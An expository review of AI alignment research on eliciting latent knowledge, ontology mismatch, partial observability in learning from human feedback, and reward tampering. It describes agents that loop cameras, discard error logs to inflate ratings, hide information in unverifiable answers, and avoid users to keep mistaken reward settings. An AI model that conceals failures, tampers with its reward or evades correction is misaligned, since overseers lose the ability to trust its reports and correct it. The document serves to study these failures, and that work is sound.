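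Gradient descent could instead improve the human's model directly. In a speculative method called imitative generalisation, an algorithm searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would most improve her predictions. But the best net for predicting video may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. Or it might keep the old names and attach them to something else, which would be worse if she didn't notice. With such a net she could forecast the footage very well but couldn't label anything except the footage. She would be in much the same position as de Blanc's agent when it adopts a quantum model and can't find the atoms its goal refers to.

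A person given the new net would still have an advantage over someone who had to discover it. Christiano and colleagues compare her to people who receive the code of the simulation they live in. Working out the rules might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to tables and chairs might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with that hope, because a training method needs an explicit test for the right match.

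### Penalties on complexity and computing time

When the labels can't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, training could still favour one based on how it works, for instance by penalising complexity. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A complexity penalty favours the direct translator while those definitions are shorter than the human's model, and the human simulator once they are longer. The human's model stays the same size however large the predictor grows, but the definitions may get longer as more layers separate everyday objects from the predictor's variables.

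Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. Their imagined humans see only counts of live cells and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. But the human's rule about diagonal movement is hardly longer for a pattern of 10,000 cells than for a pattern of five.

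A penalty on computing time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole picture of the situation, while the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may need to consult a great many of them. The simulator could need little computing time by comparison, unless the training questions are hard for it. Questions that are hard for both reporters, such as one that depends on an encrypted message, don't help. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make translation faster than simulation.

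Another proposal is to penalize the reporter for how much of the predictor's computing time it uses. The predictor computes the video last, so an honest reporter can say "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, without waiting to see whether the footage will show it. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and who will steal only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that the human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can settle either question will therefore say "safe" before the honest reporter can answer.

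In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the Center had listed, so the Center had to look for a new counterexample to each winner.

Sam Marks won with a proposal about continuity. In a series of thefts, a robber puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second at first and halving the time with each attempt. By the tenth, he needs about two thousandths of a second, and the movement falls between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth. A penalty on abrupt changes might therefore expose the human simulator. The Center replied that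 a predictor might store its picture of the world as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence alters it only slightly but greatly changes what it describes, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. The human simulator's answers contain little of this information. But a reporter could hide the information in answers to questions that no person can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The organisers granted that the harder versions of this counterexample need a substantive extra assumption about the world. None of the main families of proposals has solved the worst case, but some of the counterexamples depend on increasingly specific kinds of predictor.

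Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model has the right structure, whereas a human simulator searches for a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues had no definition of what counts as the reason for consistency. The Alignment Research Center later took up a related idea under the name mechanistic anomaly detection.

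### Values that refer to a person's own model

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) traces the mismatch to human values, which concern latent variables, the things a model infers instead of observing. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables in human models, since the senses receive only signals such as light and sound. People want these things to be real, not just apparent. But a latent variable belongs to a model and may match nothing outside it. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, no camera will help an AI serve that value, because there are presumably no ghosts in the world or in the AI's model.

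If an AI that tries to help such a person adopts her model, it will predict badly wherever she is mistaken, but a better model may not contain the variables that her values depend on. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the variables in hers, and to define "correspond". Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification, their name for finding the map c when the system's model is probabilistic.

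Even the claim that a looped camera deceives the evaluator depends on a correspondence c that maps states of the predictor's model to states of the owner's model. The diamond's owner values states of her own model, so the true value V(s) of a state s in the predictor's model should be written V(c(s)). Without c, the evaluator's score has no true value to differ from. This is the best reason to put the mismatch first, because the other descriptions of the gap assume this correspondence.

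Wentworth's opening example shows how much the correspondence can hide. An AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives low ranks to worlds where the pictures include news of mass killings, but overlooks killings that never reached the news. The AI may then conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news. Wentworth points out that calling this an error already assumes a solution to the pointers problem. The person knows what a killing is and would change her ranking if the pictures showed one, so her problem is a lack of information, unlike that of the person who cares about ghosts.

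Asking the evaluator to rank the AI's actions would not necessarily help. A premodern thinker judging a plan that involved genetic engineering might have no concept in his model of the world that corresponds to the plan, though he could still understand some of its consequences, such as a failed harvest.

The diamond is an easier case than the ghosts. Wentworth thinks at least some latent variables correspond to real patterns. Trees, for example, occur all over the Earth, and examining one teaches you about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could find the pattern useful. A diamond on a pedestal seems no harder to identify than a tree.

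### How much of the difficulty is a mismatch

Christiano and colleagues restrict their claims to what they call narrow questions, which already mean something to the human and which anyone who knew the facts could answer without ambiguity. Whether a camera shows the real room is a narrow question, and they describe such facts as "pretty straightforward" and not "philosophically fraught". If a person thinks that bad air causes flu and the AI's model has viruses instead, Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about bad air against a training method, because the person's concept is too vague.

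The AI also doesn't have to explain the mechanism. It may attribute the tampering to chance or to something beyond the evaluator's understanding, as long as it doesn't claim that the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. An evaluator with no variable for the mechanism could therefore still learn the truth through a variable she does have, the diamond's location. If the translation works, the missing concept is a less serious problem than it first seems.

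An appendix on related work compares this problem with de Blanc's. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" in roughly the established sense of mapping an AI's model to a human's so that human goals become usable in the AI's terms. They considered "narrow ontology identification" as a title. Earlier writers paid more attention to borderline cases. They also paid more attention to agents whose own ontology changes as they learn, whereas Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor trained by gradient descent, a difference they call mostly one of framing. In a footnote, they point out that de Blanc's map has the fault that the looped camera exposed. The human simulator has the same fault.

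The change of framing alters who has the problem. De Blanc's agent can't interpret its own goal, whereas the SmartVault's owner can interpret hers and the predictor has no goal. Her model and the predictor's each work separately, but they lack a connection between them.

Christiano and colleagues were also unsure how much this connection matters. They split the difficulty of ELK into ontology identification and learned optimisation, where a predictor runs its own learning or planning processes, which build further models. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

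The two reporters would do equally well on the training data even if the predictor used exactly the human's concepts, but a modest penalty on complexity would then be enough to select the direct translator. If a single variable in the predictor stood for "the diamond is in the room", the direct translator would only have to read that variable, while the other reporter would have to simulate a whole person. These penalties fail when the human concept is a complicated function of the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be true of large language models, whose internal computations they found only partly recognisable, but they also thought such models might use mostly human concepts.

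## The view that the evaluator lacks information, not concepts

In 2017, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters mistook this for a grasp and rewarded it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the case as an early example of mistaken beliefs producing mistaken feedback. The raters knew the difference between holding a ball and being in front of one, and a second camera angle would probably have shown them which the hand was doing.

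On the information view, people already have the concepts they need to understand most hidden mechanisms. They know what a looped camera or a rigged test is, and lack only the observation that would reveal one. If so, the right theory is partial observability, the study of decisions made when part of the state is hidden, and translating between ontologies is unnecessary.

### How a belief becomes a score

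Lang and colleagues work out this theory for learning from human feedback. Let s now stand for a whole run, meaning the sequence of states that the world passes through, and let G(s) be its true value. If B(s | o) is the human's belief, the probability she gives to each run after seeing the observations o, then her estimate of the run's value is

G_obs(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s).

When she compares two logs, o and o′, she prefers the first with probability σ(β(G_obs(o) − G_obs(o′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the log with the higher estimate. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in estimates, so with enough comparisons the learner recovers G_obs up to a constant. It then trains the policy to maximise G_obs instead of G. Lang and colleagues consider this model optimistic because people make other mistakes as well.

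In their CUDA example, the drivers are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further r. The agent can keep the error messages or discard them. As before, p is the probability the human assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The table uses r = 1 and two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (CUDA succeeds 50% of the time, p = 0.5) | Human's estimate | True value (CUDA succeeds 10% of the time, p = 0.9) | Human's estimate |
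|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When CUDA succeeds half the time, the best policy logs its errors, but the human assigns a higher value to discarding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the trained policy has a higher estimated value than the best policy, and the human overestimates its value by more on average. Here the human overestimates the trained policy's value by 1.5 and estimates the best policy's value exactly.

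Only a very suspicious rater would remove this incentive. A logged failure is worth −4 to the human, and a silent log is worth 1 − p(5 + r), where p is the probability the rater assigns to a silent log concealing a failure. The silent log is therefore worth more unless p exceeds 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, that threshold is about 83%, so a rater who assumes that four in five silent logs conceal a failure would still teach the agent to conceal its failures.

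When CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the human is now so suspicious of silence that she rates stopping at −4.4, and the agent gets a higher rating by attempting an installation that will probably fail and logging the failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value and the human underestimates its value by less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

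If each state always produces the same observation, training can go wrong only through deceptive inflation or overjustification. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the human overestimates a policy and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. The policy's estimated value minus its true value is E⁺ − E⁻. Suppose training selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and that no truly optimal policy has the highest estimated value. The selected policy has a higher estimated value and a lower true value than an optimal one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

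The proof doesn't assume that the policy has a model of the human, so "deceptive" describes the policy's effect on her beliefs and doesn't imply intention.

### What the feedback leaves open

Developers who knew the human's beliefs could look for values of G that would explain her choices given those beliefs, but more than one set of values may fit. Adding a function G′ to G changes none of her choices if Σₛ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every o. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the ambiguity, counting only those that some assignment of rewards to states could produce.

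In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent set errors to be discarded. The human values both kinds of success at 10. Suppose she considers them equally likely when she sees that log. Values of 0 for the ordinary kind and 20 for the kind with discarded errors also average 10, so she would make the same choices if she held those values instead. An agent trained on them would discard its errors, even though the learner had modelled the human's beliefs correctly.

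Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human whose beliefs they knew exactly. They used the two settings in the table and two settings of a similar task, in which the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four settings, and a learner that took the human's beliefs into account chose the best policy in three. In the
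 setting where CUDA succeeded half the time, it wrongly chose to discard the errors. The theory leaves an ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success in the other one to luck. In the NumPy task, the choices determine G up to a constant.

They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This offers little reassurance, because developers can't write down B for a real person even roughly. In a complex environment, people don't form beliefs about the whole state, let alone about every possible sequence of states.

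### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace runs with features that matter to the human, such as whether a piece of code contains a security vulnerability. Each run has a true strength for each feature. The human forms a believed strength from what she sees, and it may differ from the true one. She gives each feature a weight and rates the run by multiplying each believed strength by its weight and adding the results. If developers know what she believes, they can work out her weights and apply them to the true strengths.

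In one of their examples, a person reviews code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She approves a valid block of code without noticing that it contains a vulnerability. If, to use invented numbers, she gives validity a weight of 5 and a vulnerability a weight of −10, she rates the block at 5, although by her own standards it is worth −5.

If she never notices a vulnerability in any block, the −10 has no effect on her ratings, so a learner could infer a weight of +10 instead and start rewarding vulnerable code. But if she notices even one vulnerability, in another valid block, and rates that block −5, the difference between the two ratings reveals the −10. A learner that knows she missed a vulnerability in the first block can then correct that block's score from 5 to −5.

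The human can therefore be wrong about many runs without ruining her feedback. It is enough that the true feature strengths of every possible run are a weighted sum of strengths she sometimes believes a run has. This condition requires that if a bad feature can ever occur, she sometimes believes it is present.

The reviewer could see the whole block of code and knew what a vulnerability was, so she lacked neither observations nor concepts. She failed to recognise what she saw, much like the SmartVault's owner, who could see a telltale feature of the AI's plan but didn't know what it meant. The information view therefore has to cover a lack of skill as well as a lack of sensors, which means that giving the evaluator more observations is not a complete remedy.

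Nobody has a full list of the features that a person cares about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of AI models in its place:

1. A capable model reads the full run, and its internal activity stands in for the true features.
2. Another version of the model reads only what the human saw, and its activity stands in for her beliefs. It should miss whatever she misses, so it might be an earlier training checkpoint, or the same model with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator.
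3. A learner finds weights on the second version's activity that reproduce the human's ratings, then applies those weights to the capable model's activity.

For this to work, a single linear map, which Lang and Forré call a linear ontology translation, must convert the activity of both versions into the human's features. Beyond small examples, the information view therefore also needs a translation. Its requirement is weaker than the mismatch view's, because the map has to exist but nobody has to find it.

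The proposal is preliminary, and their paper does not test it. They consider the imitation of human beliefs its most speculative part, since a model can imitate a person in its outputs without sharing her mistakes internally. They cite experiments in which a model's internal activity sometimes showed whether a statement was true even when the model's output was wrong.

### When the prior is zero

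If h is again the proposition that a hidden mechanism operated, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

P(h | o) / P(not h | o) = [P(h) / P(not h)] × [P(o | h) / P(o | not h)].

Suppose the evaluator receives a series of independent clues, each ten times more likely if somebody has looped the camera. Six clues bring initial odds of one to a million to even, and a hundred clues do the same for odds of one to 10¹⁰⁰. If her initial odds are zero, no number of clues will change them, because zero multiplied by any finite number is zero. In that case, she is in effect missing a variable rather than information.

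If the evaluator sees something that only the hidden mechanism could have produced, her model gives P(o) = 0, and she can't update by Bayes' rule because she would have to divide zero by zero. She must find a new model some other way. This is the closest the information view comes to an ontological crisis, but only her beliefs have to change. She still knows that she wants the diamond to be in the room.

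The policy's incentives don't change abruptly when p reaches zero. When CUDA succeeds half the time, the human's estimate for discarding errors is 4.5 if p = 0.5, 5.97 if p = 0.01, and 6 if p = 0. But a clue that is a thousand times more likely if the agent hid a failure raises a suspicion of 1% to about 91% and leaves a suspicion of zero unchanged. At zero, her ratings also don't depend on how much she would dislike a hidden failure, so a learner could assign it any value.

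People seldom rule things out completely, and they can think of new possibilities. A belief model that developers write down is more rigid, because any state they leave out stays at probability zero.

Lang and Forré's feature approach makes a zero prior less damaging. The SmartVault's owner cares about whether the diamond is there, not about the camera. If she has ever seen an empty pedestal and rated it badly, that rating shows how she values a missing diamond. The learner can then apply that value to a theft hidden by looped footage, even though she considers such a theft impossible. Someone or something other than the owner must still recognise that the diamond is gone and that the footage has misled her.

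### Evaluators that hold no beliefs

A unit test has no prior, not even a prior of zero, and a score rarely determines which belief we could attribute to it. If a test awards full marks for every pass, we could attribute to it the belief that passing programs always work. But a rating of 0.4 for the silent CUDA log fits both a person who gives a hidden failure a 10% probability and sets r at 1, and a person who gives it 6% and sets r at 5.

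A more useful question is what evidence would change the score. Only a different output changes a unit test's score, so the test has a missing variable, even if the engineer who wrote it could list ten ways to rig it.

A frozen reward model is a mixed case. Its weights reflect the average suspicion of the people who rated its training examples. If some of them saw a command that discards errors and gave the run a lower score, the model may also give a lower score to a new log with a similar command. It can't respond to evidence outside its input, such as an engineer's discovery that the harness is faulty. If a mechanism leaves no sign in that input, the reward model is as limited as the unit test.

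A reward model can also do worse than its raters because it receives more information than they do. In the standard set-up that Lang and colleagues analyse, the model receives the full run during training, while the raters see only part of it. The model could then learn that discarding errors goes with high ratings, and reward the command that discards them. Where the only problem is that the raters lack information, Lang and Forré propose limiting the model to what the raters saw while it learns from their ratings.

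The information view is therefore right about most of the people involved, but the policy trains against the harness and scoring rule they built. If an engineer knows that the harness can be rigged, her knowledge doesn't affect the score until she changes one or the other.

### One theft with two descriptions

In a forum discussion of ontology identification, a commenter argued that the same case can be described either as a failure of translation or as an error by the human. Suppose an AI steals a diamond and the human gives a high reward to a hacked video that still shows it. We can say that she doesn't understand what the AI knows, which makes it a problem of ontology. Or we can say that she values the real diamond but is biased towards giving high rewards whenever the video shows one.

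The two accounts agree on everything the evaluator does. Here s is again a state in the AI's model. She bases her reward on h(O(s)), the description she infers from what she sees, instead of c(s), the correct description. Her reward is the same whether we treat h(O(s)) as a bad translation of s or as a mistaken belief about c(s).

The commenter's argument uses a planner, a rule that turns a person's goals into behaviour. Let U be her goal in the AI's terms, let τ⁻¹ translate her concepts into the AI's, and let d be her planner. Her behaviour is then d(U∘τ⁻¹). We can define another planner, d′, that includes the translation, so that d′(U) is the same behaviour. A sufficiently broad model of human error can therefore account for any failure of translation. The commenter called this a trivial sense in which better models of human error would be enough, and doubted that the choice between these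 descriptions mattered much in practice.

Another participant thought it could change what researchers work on. With a good translation, they can find out what the AI knows and have little need for a detailed model of human error. But if they have only the model of human error, they may know exactly what the person wants and still have to express it in the AI's terms.

We can't tell from the owner's past behaviour whether she lacks information or concepts, but we can test this by telling her in plain words that the camera is playing old footage. If she lowers her rating at once, she was missing a fact. Giving her the raw data is a different test, because she may not be able to interpret it. Someone would then have to use the AI's model to explain it in her own terms.

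The descriptions also differ in what developers must supply. B(s | o) needs an entry for every state that matters. An engineer can write the entry for "the agent discarded the error messages". For tricks like this, which people can already name, the information view is the better account, and it gives developers something to calculate. If only the AI's model represents a trick, developers have to get the entry from that model, and someone must establish whether the diamond is gone in that state. Lang and colleagues consider letting the human question the AI, which might remove the need to model the human's beliefs, but they acknowledge that this would require translating the AI's ontology into a human one.

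## The view that the problem is reward tampering

A gambler who has bet on the temperature in Paris gains by heating the thermometer, because the reading decides his bet and he can reach the instrument. We can see this without knowing what concepts the people settling the bets have. Everitt and colleagues similarly use causal diagrams, which don't refer to anyone's ontology, to work out whether an AI agent would gain by controlling the process that produces its reward. De Blanc had a similar worry about signals an agent might manipulate.

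An agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the information that program receives. Everitt and colleagues assumed the agent chooses actions to maximise reward, and set aside the question of what goals a trained network acquires. In 2021, they thought existing agents mostly couldn't tamper in serious ways. They wanted designs that would give even a very capable agent no reason to tamper, because they expected it to get around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process.

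### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a network of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In the simplest case, the agent sees the state S₁ and chooses an action A₁. Together they determine the next state, S₂, which determines the reward R₂. The intended way to earn reward is therefore the path

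A₁ → S₂ → R₂.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In a diagram, a variable can therefore be worth controlling only if it lies on a path that follows the arrows from a decision to a reward. If every such path from the variable to a reward runs through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

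Suppose you read a weather forecast before choosing a coat, and your comfort depends on both the coat and the weather. You would gain from a more accurate forecast, but not from changing the forecast to "sunny", because the forecast affects your comfort only through your choice of coat. The gambler's thermometer is different because its reading determines his winnings without any further decision by him.

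A diagram can prove only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow means that one variable may depend on another, not that it does. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the arrows are still there but the agent gains nothing by tampering. The diagrams also describe ways of getting reward that exist whether or not the agent has noticed them. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit them, remarking that competence often comes before comprehension.

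### Changing the reward function

The reward function that developers build usually matches the one they intend only under certain conditions, for instance that the agent doesn't edit the program that computes the reward or interfere with the feedback used to train it. An agent tampers with its reward function when it changes the function by breaking such a condition.

Everitt and colleagues base one example on a real bug. In some versions of a Super Mario game, a player can run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could perhaps use this to set its own score. In another example, which is hypothetical, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

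They compare possible remedies in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The developers intend each diamond to be worth +1 and each rock −1, but the settings start the wrong way round. The agent can switch a setting by standing on the square that holds it. If it walks over the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Let θᴿₜ stand for the settings at time t. The agent now has another path to reward:

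A₁ → θᴿ₂ → R₂.

An agent that maximises observed reward will set the observed reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect both. Each rock then adds 1 to the observed reward but subtracts 1 from the intended reward.

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and call it current reward function optimisation. The agent uses its present reward function to score the future states it predicts. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θᴿₖ) over future times t, where an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θᴿₜ). Later settings no longer affect the score of a given state, so the path above disappears. A longer one can remain:

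A₁ → θᴿ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

New settings would change the agent's later actions, which it evaluates by its present settings. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to keep its settings as they are, including any mistakes. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks.

Developers can instead make the agent plan as if its present settings would govern all its later actions. The agent then doesn't take the longer path, avoid the user or touch the settings. It walks over the user's square, which is next to where it starts, and then gathers diamonds as intended. But it has no reason to seek the correction, so the good result depends partly on where the user stands.

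The analysis rests on three assumptions about the settings:

- They affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate.
- They carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise an agent might change them in order to learn from the user's reaction.
- The reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on the settings then in force.

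An agent that ignores future changes to its settings doesn't need the assumption about information.

Another remedy makes the intended reward function the agent's goal. The function is hidden from the agent, which learns about it from the user's corrections and other feedback. Like a weather forecast, this feedback affects the agent's success only through the agent's decisions, so the agent benefits when it is informative and gains nothing by falsifying it. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible.

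But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward. The designers have to supply the relation as a probability, P(feedback | intended reward function). They might assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has corrupted. An agent with no other hypothesis lacks a variable for corruption, so it would take corrupted feedback for genuine. The remedy for tampering can therefore lack the same variable as the evaluator it replaces.

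A variant does not need such a formula. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. To do this, it must learn how the user updates the reward function. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if it had followed the safe policy. Both versions leave the agent with a reason to seek information, and it might do so in harmful ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

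### Changing what the reward function sees

In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

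The fakes change θᴼ, the link between the features that matter and the observation, and so open a path to reward through the next observation, O₂:

A₁ → θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

Some variation in θᴼ is harmless, since a camera's view changes whenever the agent turns its head. An agent tampers with the input when it moves θᴼ outside the range the developers intended.

If the agent and the reward function share one camera, the agent has some reason not to tamper with it, because it needs the camera to navigate. That reason disappears when the two use separate sensors. For example, a coding agent can read the program files directly while the harness reports something else to the evaluator.

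Researchers studied input tampering before they had these diagrams. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, which an agent can program to replace its observations with any others. They argued that a reinforcement-learning agent would program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), because no reward can exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If it expects half the maximum reward without the box, it will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 90% of the maximum, the figure is about 91%. It could reach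 this confidence by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with a goal defined on observations would also use the box. So would an agent that tries to predict its next observation, because the box could make its observations perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, since it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has programmed. Most of these results are arguments, not full proofs.

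Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, was also concerned that agents would alter their environments to get reward without doing what their designers wanted. He described observation-utility maximisers, which calculate utility from the history of their actions and observations instead of receiving a reward. A forum post called *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that the utility function in a design of this kind still takes in only what the agent can see, not what is really happening.

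This objection omits the agent's actions, which are also part of the history. A reward function could use them to give reward only if the agent has followed a particular good plan so far, which in the gridworld means moving up, moving right and stopping. According to Everitt and colleagues, such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But developers who could write that function would find it easier to program the policy directly.

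### Utility defined on a learned model

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of that model. Observations still provide evidence about the state, but the agent doesn't value them for themselves.

In one example, the environment has three variables that are each true or false. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. The hidden variable repeats what one of the visible variables showed a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can be right every time. One of the variables departs from its usual pattern in 1% of steps. If the agent overwrote its observations, the rules imply that after 70 steps it would guess correctly only about 72% of the time, and eventually no better than chance, so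 it leaves them alone. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears in an environment without chance, where an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself.

The utility function in this example refers to "the environment variable that is not observed". The phrase works because the model the agent learns has exactly one such variable. If there were none, or two, the phrase would not specify what to maximise. For agents in the physical world, Hibbard imagines that designers would describe the things they care about with words, pictures and measurements, and that the agent would match these descriptions to structures in its model. If they wanted John Smith to be healthy, the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but doesn't say how they would work, so his remedy for tampering depends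 on a solution to ontology identification.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that defining utility functions on states doesn't guarantee safety. Wireheading, a common name for this kind of tampering, is named after experiments in which rats neglected eating to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. Some utility functions may endorse self-delusion directly, and the paper's own argument for safety requires a function that depends on the state of the world behind the delusion, not on the delusion. Someone must therefore separate the two within the agent's model. This can go wrong, as it did with the looped camera, when de Blanc's method gave the looped state the full value of a diamond.

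*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a note defending Hibbard's proposal, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but adds that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about accuracy, but an accurate model doesn't guarantee that the utility function refers to the right part of it.

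### What a reward for beliefs requires

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into rewards based on beliefs. An agent that plans with a predictive model has a belief state Bₜ, which summarises what its past actions and observations imply about the future. This state might be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward function scores Bₜ instead of the latest observation. If the agent knows that it has taped fake diamonds to the lens, its belief state can still record where the real diamond is, so the fakes need not increase its reward.

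The agent might then try to tamper with its own predictive model. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive as before, by making the agent plan as if its present model would govern all its later actions. They still require the reward function to read the belief state correctly. If it misreads some belief states, the agent can get reward by entering those without tampering with anything.

Their example of a misreading involves two predictive models. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first number gives 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, so switching models reverses the agent's preferences even though the world hasn't changed.

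This is a small-scale ontological crisis, a kind of problem that a reward defined on observations avoids. A reward defined on beliefs can remove the incentive to tamper with sensors, but it needs a new translation whenever the model's internal code changes. An agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to prevent updates to its model, unless it can arrange for the reward function to change as well.

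The belief state must also contain the relevant fact, which here is the diamond's location. Tracking the diamond helps a model predict observations only if some possible future observation depends on the diamond. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its view and see the real diamond again, so a good predictor keeps track of it. If a camera played a loop forever and no other sensor could reveal the theft, a model could predict every observation correctly without tracking the diamond. No reward function could then recover the diamond's location from the model's beliefs.

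### Why the SmartVault still fails

The AI that guards the SmartVault already uses the remedy for tampering with the reward function. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues identify its search procedure as what Everitt and colleagues call current reward function optimisation. The search scores each predicted video with the current rating model, so a plan can't raise its score by rewriting that model. But the search can still choose a plan that produces looped footage or a fake diamond, because the current model scores those videos highly.

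Suppose the owner instead rewarded beliefs by scoring the predictor's internal state. She would need a function that takes this state and returns whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator would do this correctly. The human simulator uses the state only to forecast what a person would conclude from the video, so with it she would in effect be rewarding observations again, and the incentive to loop the camera would return.

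The diagrams can't help her choose between the two, because they contain an arrow from the belief state to the reward in both cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe eliciting latent knowledge as one possible solution to sensor tampering. On this point the mismatch view is more basic than the tampering view, because it concerns a step that the remedy presupposes.

The tampering view also needs some interpretation before anyone can draw a diagram. Everitt and colleagues write that an ordinary description of states and actions is not enough to identify tampering with a reward function. Someone must first say which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the developers intended. θᴼ likewise has no meaning until someone chooses the features that matter. These choices are easy for a test script or a camera, but harder when the route to reward involves processes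 that only the agent's model represents.

### Tampering without a gap, and a gap without tampering

A representational gap exists when the policy's model distinguishes two outcomes to which the evaluator gives the same score. The table applies both this definition and Everitt et al.'s definition of tampering to some versions of the vault.

| What happens | Is it reward tampering? | Does a representational gap explain the failure? |
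|---|---|---|
| The AI overwrites the scoring program or writes in its own score | Yes, with the reward function | No, because a program with perfect concepts would fail in the same way |
| The AI forges the ratings that train the evaluator | Yes, with the reward function, through its feedback | Yes, if the learner has no hypothesis for forged ratings |
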